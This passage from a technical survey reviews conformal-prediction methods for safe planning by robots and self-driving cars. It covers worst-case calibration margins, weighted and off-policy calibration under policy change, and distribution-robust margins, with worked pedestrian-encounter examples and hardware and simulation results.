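The hardware test used four to eight real chairs in 30 layouts. Each method ran once per layout, for 60 trials in all, and the target was again 85% safety. The worst-case margin was 0.73 metres and the averaged margin was 0.02 metres, both from simulation.

90% of the trials were safe with the larger margin. With the smaller one, the map was wrong in every trial and the robot hit a chair in half of them. Paths to the goal were about equally long with either margin. The gap between the methods is too large to be luck, but 27 safe trials out of 30 are compatible with a true safety rate of about 73% to 98%, so the test alone does not confirm the 85% figure.

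Mei and colleagues also report that their method reduced misdetections by 93.3%. The baseline had misdetections in all 30 trials, so their method had them in two. Three trials were unsafe, however, so at least one collision must have happened even though the map was correct. The deterministic half of the composite claim assumes that the planner knows the robot's position and can predict its motion within known bounds, and on a real robot that half can fail too.

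The 2025 revision raised the average walking speed from 0.4 to 1.5 metres per second and tested 15 more layouts. Collisions occurred in 20% of trials with the worst-case margin and in 66.7% with the averaged one. Three collisions in 15 trials is above the permitted 15%, but not by enough to show that the limit was violated. The revision reused the old calibration on the grounds that only the speeds in the set of states had changed, not the positions. That is valid if an image depends on where the camera is but not on how fast it moves. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives blur at high speed as an example of speed affecting the image.

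### The price of covering every viewpoint

A worst-case margin is as large as the worst viewpoint requires, even if the robot never goes there. In the hardware test, the margin reduced a 1.8-metre gap between chairs to about 0.4 metres. In simulation, rotating the chairs so that wall-aligned boxes fitted them badly increased the margin to 1.10 metres, and the robot often got stuck.

A better description of the obstacles helped more than a weaker guarantee would have. The revision replaces the boxes with the output of NU-MCC, a network that estimates the distance from each point in the room to the nearest surface. A point counts as occupied if its estimated distance is at most q, so raising q enlarges each obstacle while following its shape. The proof carries over unchanged because it requires only that the obstacles grow as q increases. In the rooms with rotated chairs, the robot reached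 its goal more often, still without collisions. The abstract reports a 46% improvement and the results section 40%.

Geng and colleagues reduce the conservatism differently. They divide the state space into regions and calibrate a separate bound for each, so that one region with poor views does not enlarge the margin everywhere. For a simulated car that steers by images and a small racing car with a laser scanner, this gave much tighter predictions of where the car could end up than bounds that vary only with time. But their calibration runs come from one known, fixed controller, so a new controller would need new runs. The two ideas could be combined by dividing e(s, E) by a fixed weight for each region before taking the maximum. This would keep the score independent of the planner while allowing smaller margins where the network is reliable.

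### Viewpoints outside the set

No one can check infinitely many viewpoints, so the set 𝒱 is a finite sample. The planner builds its paths from the same sample, which is the paper's justification for step 2 of the proof. The sample size is 400 states in the main text but 2,000 in the appendix. With samples of 1,050 and 1,500 states, the margin was slightly smaller, around 0.7 metres, but the robot reached the goal in only 47% and 57% of rooms, probably because the planner had too few states to build a path from.

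A robot also passes through states between the sampled ones and may take an image there. Lindemann and colleagues note in their survey that extending a bound from sampled states to all states requires assumptions about the continuity of the sensor and the estimator. These assumptions are hard to justify for a camera among furniture, where half a step sideways can bring a hidden chair into view.

The problem grows when the perception system's output depends on past images as well as the current one. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the worst-case score to a robot that labels each cell of its map as a person, car, truck, tree or free space and must keep a different distance from each. Each label combines all images so far, so the error depends on the robot's route, and the maximum has to cover every possible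 path instead of every viewpoint. The paper approximates this maximum with ten random paths in each of 50 calibration environments. In 61 new environments with a 90% target, all labels were covered in 90.2% of runs.

One path per environment gave 90.3%, and 20 paths gave 90%. The sampled maximum was thus good enough here even when taken over a single path, presumably because the planner's routes resembled the sampled ones. Sundarsingh and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their case, and that the guarantee strictly requires all paths. A planner that took unusual routes would be a harder test.

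### Rooms that differ, and rooms that react

The proof holds for any change to the planner, but it requires the new room to come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. When Sundarsingh and colleagues violated this requirement by varying the number and position of the trees and changing the light from midday to dusk and dawn, the share of runs with correct labels fell from 90.2% to 80.3%.

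This matters for the walking robot because the method practically forces engineers to calibrate in simulation. Even 400 viewpoints in each of 400 rooms require 160,000 images, each with a known correct answer. Mei and colleagues used computer models of real furniture and chose depth images because these differ less between simulation and reality than color images. These precautions are sensible, but they don't prove that the distributions match. The hardware layouts also contained four to eight chairs, while the calibration rooms had one to five. A room with more chairs has more chances for a large error, so it probably needs a larger margin.

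The method also assumes that obstacles don't move. Once the filter marks space as free, it never changes it back, so a person who stepped into a cleared spot would not appear on the map. A different filter could fix this, but the score would still be a problem if people respond to the robot, because the environment would no longer be drawn before the planner acts. Engineers can take the score's maximum over a fixed room by moving a simulated camera throughout it, but to do the same for a crowd, they would have to know how people would respond to every possible planner. Later methods that recalibrate under each new controller avoid this by measuring only how people respond to the current one.

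## 2024: reweighting calibration data when the policy changes

The worst-case margin of Mei and colleagues has to cover viewpoints that the robot never visits. Engineers who know exactly how the new controller's choices differ from the old one's can use a smaller margin. They reweight the recorded runs, giving more weight to those the new controller would produce more often and less to those it would rarely produce. The basic method dates from 2019, and by 2024 researchers had extended it to feedback loops and to several interacting agents.

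### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, considered a shift in which some inputs become more common and others rarer, while the distribution of outcomes for each input stays the same. The likelihood ratio w(x) is the probability of input x under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one.

Ordinary conformal prediction gives each of the N calibration scores, and the unseen score of the new run, an equal share of 1/(N + 1). The weighted version gives calibration run i the share

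pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_N) + w(x_new)),

and reserves w(x_new) divided by the same sum for the new run. Nobody knows the new score yet, so the method treats it as infinite. The calibrated quantile q is the calibration score at which the shares, added up from the smallest score, first reach 1 − α. If the new run's own share exceeds α, they never do, and q is infinite.

To see why this works, suppose all N + 1 runs are shuffled and we can't tell which one is new. If the runs are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. If the new run came from a different distribution, run i is the new one with probability pᵢ. The earlier argument about ranks still holds with these probabilities in place of equal ones.

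Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with two groups of data, and a similar example with invented numbers works for the self-driving car. Under the old controller, 20% of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen at crossings. A new route planner raises this to 40%, but pedestrians at a crossing behave as before. An encounter at a crossing therefore has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and one elsewhere has a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Of the 100 calibration runs, 20 are at crossings, and these include the ten largest error scores. Without weights and with α = 0.1, q is the 91st smallest score, so nine scores lie above it. With weights, the calibration runs add up to 20 × 2 + 80 × 0.75 = 100, and a new run at a crossing brings the total to 102. The weight above q can be at most 10% of this, or 10.2. The new run's weight of 2 counts toward that limit, which leaves 8.2, enough for four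 calibration runs at crossings. So q rises from the tenth-largest score to the fifth-largest.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of airfoil noise, with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% after they resampled the test data to create one. Exact weights brought coverage back to 90.8%, and weights that they estimated with a classifier gave 91.0%. These are averages over 5,000 random splits of the data. In individual splits, coverage varied more than it had without a shift, because a few heavily weighted points carry much of the information. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

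n̂ = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the crossing example, n̂ = 100²/125 = 80, so 100 weighted runs are about as informative as 80 unweighted ones. In the airfoil test, unweighted calibration with n̂ points and no shift produced almost the same spread in coverage as weighted calibration under shift.

### When the data determine the policy

These weights assume that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) examined a case where it does. Protein engineers measure some sequences, train a model on the measurements, and use it to choose the next sequence to make. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift and give vision-based self-driving algorithms as another example.

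To find the weight of point i, the method replaces it with the new point in the data, retrains the model and computes how likely the retrained model would have been to choose point i. The weight is this probability divided by the probability of point i under the original distribution. In general, the method must repeat the retraining for every candidate value of the unknown outcome, although for some simple models N + 1 trainings are enough.

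Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with known brightness. With a 90% target, coverage for blue fluorescence never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. But they widened as the engineers pursued high predicted brightness more aggressively. In a second test, on the shell proteins of a virus used in gene therapy, more than 17% of the chosen sequences had infinite intervals at the most aggressive setting.

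If data are plentiful, splitting them avoids the retraining. One part determines the policy and the other is for calibration. Fixing the first part also fixes the policy, so the ordinary weights apply.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, removed the remaining restrictions on how data points may depend on each other. Let f be the joint probability density of all N + 1 data points in a given order. If someone knows the values but not their order, the probability that value i belongs to the new point is

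pᵢ = (sum of f over all orderings that put value i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any joint density f. For exchangeable data, f is the same for every ordering, and pᵢ = 1/(N + 1). For independent data with a covariate shift, the formula reduces to the weights of Tibshirani and colleagues. The general form is useless in practice. A set of 200 data points has about 10³⁷⁵ orderings, and engineers use conformal prediction because they do not know f.

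The formula becomes practical when the unknown parts of f cancel. Prinster and colleagues consider an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an input based on everything it has observed, while the distribution of outcomes for a given input never changes. The outcome probabilities are then the same in every ordering, so they cancel and leave only the algorithm's choice probabilities, which the designer knows. With 32 initial data points and ten further choices, the sum still has about 5 × 10¹⁵ terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore include only the most recent d choices, which leaves about 69,000 terms for d = 3 but gives up the exact guarantee.

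In experiments with ten rounds of protein design using a neural network, weights with d = 3 or 4 kept coverage at the target, while coverage fell below it with unweighted calibration and with the one-step weights of Fannjiang and colleagues. Other experiments tested active learning, in which an algorithm selects the inputs with the most uncertain predictions for labeling. There, weights with d = 3 kept coverage at the target on all four data sets through 70 rounds, and the alternatives, including adaptive conformal inference, did not. Some intervals were again infinite. In active learning, limiting how strongly the algorithm could favor any one input prevented this without losing coverage.

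### Why the responses of other agents cancel

A similar cancellation works for a robot. A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a|x) of each control input a in situation x, where x includes the positions of the car and everyone around it. The probability of a whole run is

P(run) = p(x₁) × product over t of [π(aₜ|xₜ) × g(xₜ₊₁|xₜ, aₜ)].

Here p describes how runs begin. The function g describes how each situation leads to the next, including the car's physics and the pedestrians' reactions, and nobody knows it. But p and g are the same under both policies, so they cancel when the probability under the new policy is divided by the probability under the old one:

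w(run) = product over t of π_new(aₜ|xₜ) / π_old(aₜ|xₜ).

Each run counts as one data point, with this ratio as its weight and its largest prediction error as its score. In the pedestrian example, the designer does not need to know how strongly pedestrians react, so the loop gain κ can remain unknown, provided the calibration runs include some in which the car kept a wide distance. The unknown physics of a robot moving alone among obstacles also cancels out of the ratio.

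Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* for settings in which one or more ego agents change their policy and the others keep theirs. "Off-policy" means that the data come from a different policy than the one of interest. The derivation requires recording the ego agents' inputs as well as every agent's movements. Different inputs can lead to the same movements, so a ratio based on movements alone would have to average over the possible inputs, and that average involves g. An earlier method for single decisions, *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022), had to estimate its ratios for this reason.

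The argument assumes that people respond to what the car does, not to which controller it runs. This is reasonable for a single encounter with an unfamiliar car. The assumption would fail if people learned over several months that a certain car model always yields and began to step out in front of it, because g would then change. It would also fail if the new controller used a signal, such as flashing the headlights, that influences pedestrians but is missing from the recorded inputs.

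### Calibration has to include random inputs

The ratio is defined only if the old policy sometimes took the inputs that the new policy will take. The planners and safety filters described so far do not meet this condition, because they compute one best input and apply it. A planner with no margin might pass half a metre from a pedestrian's forecast position, and one with a margin of 0.9 metres would pass at 1.4 metres. No calibration run shows how the pedestrian responds to the wider distance. The new controller would not have produced any of the old runs, so their weights are all zero, the unseen run gets all the weight, and q is infinite.

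The calibration policy therefore has to randomise. It could choose at random among all inputs that satisfy the safety constraint, without requiring a margin. These include every input that satisfies the constraint with a margin, so the recorded runs would contain some of the behavior of every more cautious controller. The new controller must randomise too if its inputs are continuous, since any single steering angle has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

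Kuipers and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise, but the noise has to be several times larger than the change in policy. If both controllers add noise with standard deviation σ, and the new controller's intended input differs from the old one's by d, then each step divides the effective sample size by about exp(d²/σ²). For d = σ, ten steps divide it by 22,000. Noise large enough to avoid this would make a car steer erratically, which few designers would want near people, even during calibration.

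### Ratios multiply over a run

The length of the run matters as much as the size of the policy change. In a made-up example, a car chooses at each of 50 steps between holding its speed and slowing down. The old policy slows down with probability 50% and the new one with probability 60%, so the ratio of new to old probability at each step is 1.2 if the car slows down and 0.8 if it holds its speed. A run in which the car slows down every time has a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100.

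Such runs are extremely rare, and the effective sample size falls much less than one would expect from this number. The average squared ratio is (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04 per step and 1.04⁵⁰ ≈ 7.1 over the 50-step run, so with many calibration runs the effective sample size is about N/7.1. Over 200 steps, the same small change in policy raises the divisor to about 2,500.

A planner needs its margin before the run starts, but the share reserved for the new run depends on that run's weight, which depends on inputs the car has not yet chosen. To be sure of reserving enough, the designer would have to assume the largest possible weight, 9,100. Calibration weights average 1, so with 199 calibration runs the reserve would take up 98% of the total weight and q would be infinite. A finite q at α = 0.1 would require about 82,000 calibration runs.

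The designer can reduce this number by counting the rarest runs as failures. Under the new policy, only 0.6% of runs have a weight above 71. If the designer counts these as failures, reserves a weight of 71 and allows a failure rate of 9.4% for the rest, about 700 runs are enough for a finite bound. This calculation is easy here because the choice probabilities are the same in every situation. For a real controller, the designer would have to estimate how often large weights occur.

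*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) analyses how much weighting weakens calibration-conditional guarantees. Its version of the weighted quantile leaves out the new run's weight and uses a higher quantile level instead. With weights of at most 4, and both α and δ at 5%, the paper's sharper formula needs 1,100 calibration points to give a useful bound, while a simpler one needs 9,600. The paper also proves that, for some score distributions, every way of setting the bound loses at least as much precision as dividing the sample size by the average squared weight would. In the example of the slowing car, the average squared weight is the factor of 7.1.

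### Tests with several agents

Kuipers and colleagues ran two simulations with a target coverage of 95%. In the first, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Each followed its own neural network policy and saw the other agents' positions, so when one agent changed its policy, the others could react. The calibration policy took a random action 10% of the time. The new policy had an added tendency to move down, with a probability between 10% and 30% at each step. The method predicted the paths of all three agents for up to 12 steps.

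Unweighted calibration missed the target even at the smallest change, and its coverage fell by up to 20%. The weighted method kept 95% coverage until the added probability reached 20%, then fell somewhat short. The shortfall came from the reserved share. Kuipers and colleagues search for the largest plausible weight by sampling possible futures from a learned simulator, and with larger changes this search missed some high weights. Up to 6.6% of test cases had an unbounded region.

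In the second simulation, a race car took random actions 20% of the time during calibration and between 30% and 70% of the time afterwards. The table compares the coverage of predictions four steps ahead.

| Random actions under the new policy | Calibrated on the new policy | Old data, unweighted | Old data, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 94.2% | 93.9% | 94.8% |
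| 70% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 95.5% |

The weighted method came closest to the target, but the test was easy. Even after the largest policy change, unweighted calibration fell only about one percentage point below calibration on fresh data from the new policy. The search for the largest weight used the true simulator instead of a learned one, and the two opponents followed preset lines around the track, so they hardly reacted to the car. Kuipers and colleagues mention that larger shifts can lead to trivial guarantees, but they omitted those results for lack of space.

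The first simulation is therefore more relevant to closed-loop shift, but its policies were random by design and its predictions covered at most 12 steps. A car that replans ten times a second takes 12 steps in about a second, while an encounter at a crossing can last about ten seconds.

### When the ratios are estimates

Engineers who design the calibration policy know its action probabilities. If the calibration data come from human drivers, they have to estimate them. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, show that coverage with estimated weights ŵ is at least

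1 − α − ½ E|ŵ − w|,

where the average is over runs of the old policy. The estimated weights are the exact weights for some other distribution, and the guarantee holds for that one. The last term is the total variation distance between it and the true distribution under the new policy, meaning the most by which the two can differ in the probability of any event. If the weights are wrong by 0.2 on average, a 90% guarantee becomes 80%. The designer cannot calculate this loss exactly without the true weights.

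The ratios become harder to estimate as runs get longer. Foffano and colleagues predicted the total profit of a simulated business that reorders stock each day. The old policy acted at random 40% of the time, and the new ones did so between 15% and 65% of the time. At 65%, the ratio can reach 1.625 per day, which multiplies to about 16,500 over 20 days and 270 million over 40. Most ratios are close to zero and a few are enormous, so a neural network trained to predict them tends to output zero. Foffano and colleagues instead averaged recorded ratios in a table, which is possible only when there are few distinct states and outcomes. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) later gave a coverage bound, but it holds only asymptotically and still includes the error of the estimated weights.

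### The remaining circle

The designer must choose the new policy before computing the weights. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) accordingly describes weighted conformal prediction as a method for a fixed shift. In a closed loop, however, the policy depends on the calibrated bound.

In the pedestrian example with a loop gain of 0.5, calibration with no margin gave q = 0.9 metres. With a suitably random calibration policy and plenty of data, the designer could reweight the runs to match a controller with a margin of 0.9 metres. The weighted bound would be 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 metres, and the error under that controller does stay below this bound in 90% of runs. But the controller allows for an error of only 0.9 metres, so the bound does not support the safety proof. Raising the margin to 1.35 metres changes the policy and therefore the weights, and the bound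 rises to 1.575 metres.

The margin would also depend on the scores used to compute the bound, and the ordinary weights are not valid under that dependence. Splitting the data removes the dependence for one round, and the weights of Fannjiang and colleagues account for it in principle. Neither method ensures that the bound is no larger than the margin in use.

One solution is to list the candidate margins before looking at the data. With ten candidates, the designer computes a weighted bound for each at a failure probability of 1% and picks any margin that is at least as large as its own bound. The chance that the chosen margin's bound fails on the new run is at most 10%. In the example, a margin of 2 metres would qualify, because its bound is 1.99 metres. This method needs far more data, since each candidate needs at least 99 runs for a finite bound even without weights. The list may also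 contain no margin that qualifies. Without such a list, the designer has to search for a margin that covers the errors it causes, and each new margin changes the policy, so the weights computed for the previous policy are no longer correct.

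## 2025: margins that hold for every distribution within a set distance

Reweighting requires the designer to know exactly how the new controller's choices differ from the old one's. Robust conformal prediction needs only a limit on how far the distribution of error scores can move. The designer chooses a measure of distance between distributions and sets a radius. The margin must reach the target coverage under every distribution within that radius of the calibration distribution, a set called a ball. The cause of the shift does not matter, so in principle the method covers a closed-loop shift as well as a change in the weather, provided the shift stays inside the ball.

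### Distances based on probability ratios

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, measured the distance with an f-divergence. Let P₀ be the distribution of the calibration scores and P the distribution after deployment. An f-divergence compares them through the likelihood ratio of each score s:

D_f(P‖P₀) = average of f(P(s)/P₀(s)) over scores s drawn from P₀.

The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero for identical distributions and never negative. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Mei and colleagues used to measure how far their robot's states had shifted. Setting f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

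Suppose that a margin covers a share β of the scores under P₀. To find out how far coverage can fall within a ball of radius ρ, it is enough to distinguish two outcomes, a score within the margin and a score beyond it. Merging all scores into these two outcomes cannot increase the divergence. The worst possible coverage is therefore

g(β) = the smallest z between 0 and 1 for which β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

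The designer then finds the level β at which g(β) = 1 − α and sets the margin at the β-quantile of the calibration scores, with a small correction for the finite number of runs. Since g depends on f and ρ but not on the scores, a one-dimensional search finds β quickly. For the chi-squared divergence, g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)). With a 90% target, a radius of ρ = 0.01 raises β to 93.5%, and a radius of 0.1 raises it to 97.3%.

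Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, using new test sets that other researchers had built for the benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Those researchers had followed the original procedures as closely as they could, but the data still shifted enough that ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage targets. It covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust version consistently covered more, and its prediction sets were not substantially larger.

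The total variation distance is the easiest case to work out. It limits the change in the probability of every event, including the event that the score is within the margin. A shift of size ρ can therefore lower coverage by at most ρ, so g(β) = β − ρ (or zero, if that is negative), and the level rises from 1 − α to

1 − α + ρ.

With 199 calibration runs and α = 0.1, the margin is the 180th smallest score at ρ = 0, the 190th at ρ = 0.05 and the 198th at ρ = 0.09. Once ρ reaches α, the level is 100% and the method gives no useful margin, because the ball then includes distributions in which one run in ten has an arbitrarily large error. The KL and chi-squared balls have no such cut-off, because they limit how much more common a rare error can become and exclude any error that was impossible before.

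### Small movements of everything, large movements of a few

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a ball with two radii, ε and ρ. A distribution belongs to the Lévy–Prokhorov ball if one can produce it from the calibration distribution in two steps: move every score by at most ε, then replace up to a share ρ of the scores with anything at all. If Q(β) is the β-quantile of the calibration distribution, the worst-case quantile is

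Q(1 − α + ρ) + ε.

This margin is sufficient. Before the shift, a score is at most Q(1 − α + ρ) with probability at least 1 − α + ρ, and moving it by ε or less keeps it within the margin. The replacements can push at most a share ρ of the runs outside the margin, so at least 1 − α remain covered. Aolaritei and colleagues also prove that no smaller margin works for every distribution in the ball.

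The ball reduces to a total variation ball when ε = 0 and to a pure displacement ball, measured in ∞-Wasserstein distance, when ρ = 0. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the farthest that any probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The designer can also state the displacement in terms of the raw data. If the score changes by at most k per unit change in the data, a displacement of ε in the data moves the score by at most kε.

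In practice, k can be hard to determine. In one test, Aolaritei and colleagues added random noise to images and mislabeled a known share of them. They set ρ to that share. Estimating k from data gave a rather loose bound, so they instead fixed k = 2, which was large enough to keep coverage at the 90% target at every noise level they tried. Their other test used wildlife camera photographs, with calibration and test images from different locations. Some pairs of radii gave 90% coverage with about seven candidate labels per photograph, out of 182 possible labels, but they had to check coverage on the test images to find those pairs. They left an automatic method to future work.

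### The distances applied to the pedestrian example

With a loop gain of 0.5, the error score is S = Z + 0.5r, so deploying the calibrated margin of 0.9 metres adds 0.45 metres to every score.

The KL and chi-squared divergences between the new and old scores are infinite because scores above 1 metre never occurred during calibration and now occur in 45% of runs. Even a one-millimetre shift would make them infinite. The total variation distance is 0.45, which would require a quantile level of 135%, which is impossible. Only the displacement ball is usable, and with ε = 0.45 it gives a margin of 1.35 metres.

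The uniform distribution of Z is an extreme case because it ends abruptly. If Z were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the same 0.45-metre shift would have a KL divergence of 1.125. A ball of that radius raises the level from 90% to about 99.99995%, and a finite margin would then require roughly two million calibration runs. Ratio-based distances compare how probable each score is but do not account for how far apart the scores are. An error that moves from 1.00 to 1.01 metres can therefore count for as much as one that moves to 10 metres, although the difference is large for a planner, whose margin is a length.

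Total variation describes some other reactions better. Suppose that a wider berth doesn't affect most pedestrians but causes 3% of them to step into the road, several metres from where the predictor expected them. A pure displacement ball would need a radius of several metres, but the total variation distance is at most 0.03, so the 93% quantile is enough. By using both radii, the designer can allow for both kinds of reaction at once. If each metre of margin adds up to 0.1 metres to everyone's error, and 3% of pedestrians may do anything, the margin r must satisfy r = 0.93 + 0.1r, which gives 1.03 metres.

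### A radius that grows with the margin

The margin of 1.35 metres is still too small because, as in repeated reweighting, it covers only the shift that the previous margin caused. Once the planner uses the 1.35-metre margin, coverage is 67.5%.

The designer can avoid this by making the radius a function of the margin. If a margin r moves every score by at most ε(r), any margin that satisfies

q + ε(r) ≤ r

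covers the errors it causes. In the example ε(r) = 0.5r, and solving r = 0.9 + 0.5r gives 1.8 metres. The scores then lie between 0.9 and 1.9 metres, and exactly 90% of them are at most 1.8. For a general loop gain κ below 1, the solution is r = q/(1 − κ). It grows quickly as κ approaches 1, reaching 9 metres at κ = 0.9, and for κ ≥ 1 no margin works.

Total variation gives the same equation in this example, because the distance is also κr and the quantiles of a uniform distribution rise at the same rate as the level. But the solution is valid only while κr is below α = 0.1, which limits κ to values below 0.1, whereas the displacement ball works for every loop gain up to 1.

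Cauchois et al. and Aolaritei et al. both assume that the new score is independent of the calibration scores. In a closed loop it isn't, because the new score depends on the margin, which is computed from the calibration scores. This dependence made the ordinary weights invalid, but the worst-case bound can still hold. Once the calibration set is fixed, so is the margin, and the new run follows the distribution that this margin produces. If that distribution lies within ε(r) of the calibration distribution for every margin the calibration could produce, the bound holds for each calibration set separately, and so it holds on average.

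The drawback is that the margin has to cover the worst response in the ball. Even if pedestrians become more predictable when they have more room, a designer who allows for κ = 0.5 doubles the margin. With a required clearance of 0.5 metres, the car stays 2.3 metres from the forecast position instead of 1.4. The planner may not find a path that keeps this distance on a narrow street.

### Moving the center of the ball

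A ball can be small if its center is already close to the new distribution. *When Environments Shift* (February 2026), by Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, builds a planner on this idea. The planner calibrates on synthetic data for the current conditions, which it identifies by a "nuisance parameter", an observable quantity such as traffic density. The tested version generates prediction errors directly, instead of whole trajectories, using a conditional diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. The model was trained on several environments to learn how these errors depend on the nuisance parameter. The radius then needs to cover only the difference between the synthetic errors and the real ones.

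The score of a run is the largest error over all time steps, look-ahead times and agents, after dividing each error by a typical size σ for that combination. If q is the calibrated quantile of the synthetic scores and ε the displacement radius, the planner uses

r(τ|t) = σ(τ|t) × (q + ε)

as its margin at time t for a forecast of time τ, with a separate σ for each agent. The usual safety theorem then holds, provided that the true score distribution lies within the radius.

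Rahaman and colleagues tested the planner in the crowd simulator ORCA, where a car shared a two-lane corridor with two other agents, one of them oncoming in the car's own lane. They created ten environments in which the other agents moved slightly faster than in the original calibration data and headed for goals progressively farther to the side. The nuisance parameter was the agents' average sideways speed during a short initial period. They trained the diffusion model on five of the environments and tested on all ten, with a 90% target.

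They compared four ways of setting the margin:

| Source of calibration scores | Radius | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | none | frequent collisions without replanning |
| Diffusion model | none | some collisions without replanning |
| Diffusion model | estimated from test runs | target coverage in all ten environments, nearly perfect safety |
| Diffusion model | calculated from the model's training error | target coverage in all ten environments, nearly perfect safety |

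Good synthetic data were therefore not enough without a margin that held for every distribution within a set distance of them. Replanning at every step reduced collisions in the first two versions, even where coverage had worsened. As in the experiments of Mei and colleagues, safety did not rise and fall with coverage.

The claim that the method is fast enough is less convincing. Planning took 42 milliseconds per step on its own and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough because it is below a one-second limit, but the simulated car chooses a new input every 0.125 seconds. Since the score covers the whole run, the planner could perhaps draw the samples once, after measuring the nuisance parameter, and reuse them.

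The proof for the calculated radius also has a gap. It bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance that the probability must move, whereas the experiments use the ∞-Wasserstein ball, which limits the largest movement. Moving 1% of the probability by 1 metre gives a 2-Wasserstein distance of 0.1 metres and an ∞-Wasserstein distance of 1 metre, so a bound on the first does not imply the same bound on the second. Using the Lévy–Prokhorov ball can close this gap. If the root-mean-square movement is at most w, then by Chebyshev's inequality at most a share (w/ε)² of the probability moves farther than ε. For w = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 metres that share is 4%, so the designer would take the 94% quantile and add 0.5 metres. This margin is valid but much wider than one that adds only 0.1 metres.

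All the shifts in these experiments came from outside the control loop. Rahaman and colleagues set the other agents' goals and speeds themselves. The theorem assumes a single distribution of trajectories for the current conditions, regardless of how the car behaves. They leave shifts caused by other agents' reactions to the car for future work.

A larger radius would not be enough to extend the method to such shifts. If other drivers move aside for a car that keeps a wide margin, the planner would calculate its margin from their sideways speed, which the margin itself changes. A designer could add the margin to the diffusion model's inputs, but would then have to train the model on runs with many different margins and search for a margin at least as large as the bound the model produces for it.

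### How anyone could know the radius

Every guarantee so far requires the shift to be no larger than the radius. Rahaman and colleagues write that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge, and they mention treating it as a tuning parameter. Cauchois and colleagues call the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question in their work.

One proposal is to estimate the radius from variation within the calibration data. The algorithm cuts the data into slices along many random directions and considers every slice that contains at least a chosen share of the points, such as a third. It then finds a threshold that reaches the target coverage in the worst slice for most directions, and sets the radius to match. The reasoning is that future data may differ from the calibration data as much as parts of the calibration data already differ from one another. This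 is sensible for a change in the mix of streets or times of day. It can fail completely for a closed-loop shift, because calibration runs with a margin of zero look the same for every loop gain and so give the same radius.

Some designers may know more about how trajectories change than about how scores change. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), which covers predicting whether a running system will meet its specification, therefore sets the radius for whole trajectories and applies it to the scores. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) does the same. This is valid because the divergence between two score distributions never exceeds the divergence between the trajectory distributions that produced them.

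But it can be very wasteful when the controller has changed. In the earlier example, the car slows down with probability 60% instead of 50% at each of 50 steps. The total variation distance between its old and new runs is about 0.53, far above α = 0.1, even if the prediction errors have not grown. Two planners that always pass a pedestrian at different distances have no runs in common, so the total variation distance between their runs is 1, the maximum. A useful radius therefore has to limit how far the distribution of scores can shift, rather than the distribution of runs.

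*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates a change in the inputs from a change in the outcomes for a given input. It corrects the first by reweighting and uses a ball only for the second. For a car with randomised inputs, the designer could compute the weights from the known action probabilities and use the ball only for changes the weights don't correct, such as pedestrians learning that this model of car always yields. The ball could then be smaller, although its radius would still be an assumption.

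New runs under the deployed controller provide direct evidence. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, bound the loss of coverage by a transport distance between the calibration scores and the new ones, using new data whose outcomes are still unknown. This helps when outcomes are expensive to obtain, as in medicine, but it helps less in driving, where a car's sensors show within a few seconds where the pedestrian went. Their bound applies to the loss averaged over all target levels from 0 to 100%, so the loss at the 90% level could exceed it.

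Rahaman and colleagues estimate the radius from a few test runs, which raises two problems in a closed loop. First, a small sample can miss rare reactions. If 2% of pedestrians respond in a new way, there is a 67% chance that 20 new runs contain no such response. Second, the estimate applies only to the margin used in those runs. Tests with a margin of 0.9 metres would reveal a displacement of 0.45 metres, but the designer needs the displacement at 1.8 metres, and must either assume that the response is linear or derive a limit from the system's sensitivity to the margin. A designer with enough runs under the new controller to estimate the radius well could instead discard the old data and calibrate directly on the new runs.

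## 2025: recalibrating under the new controller until the margin settles

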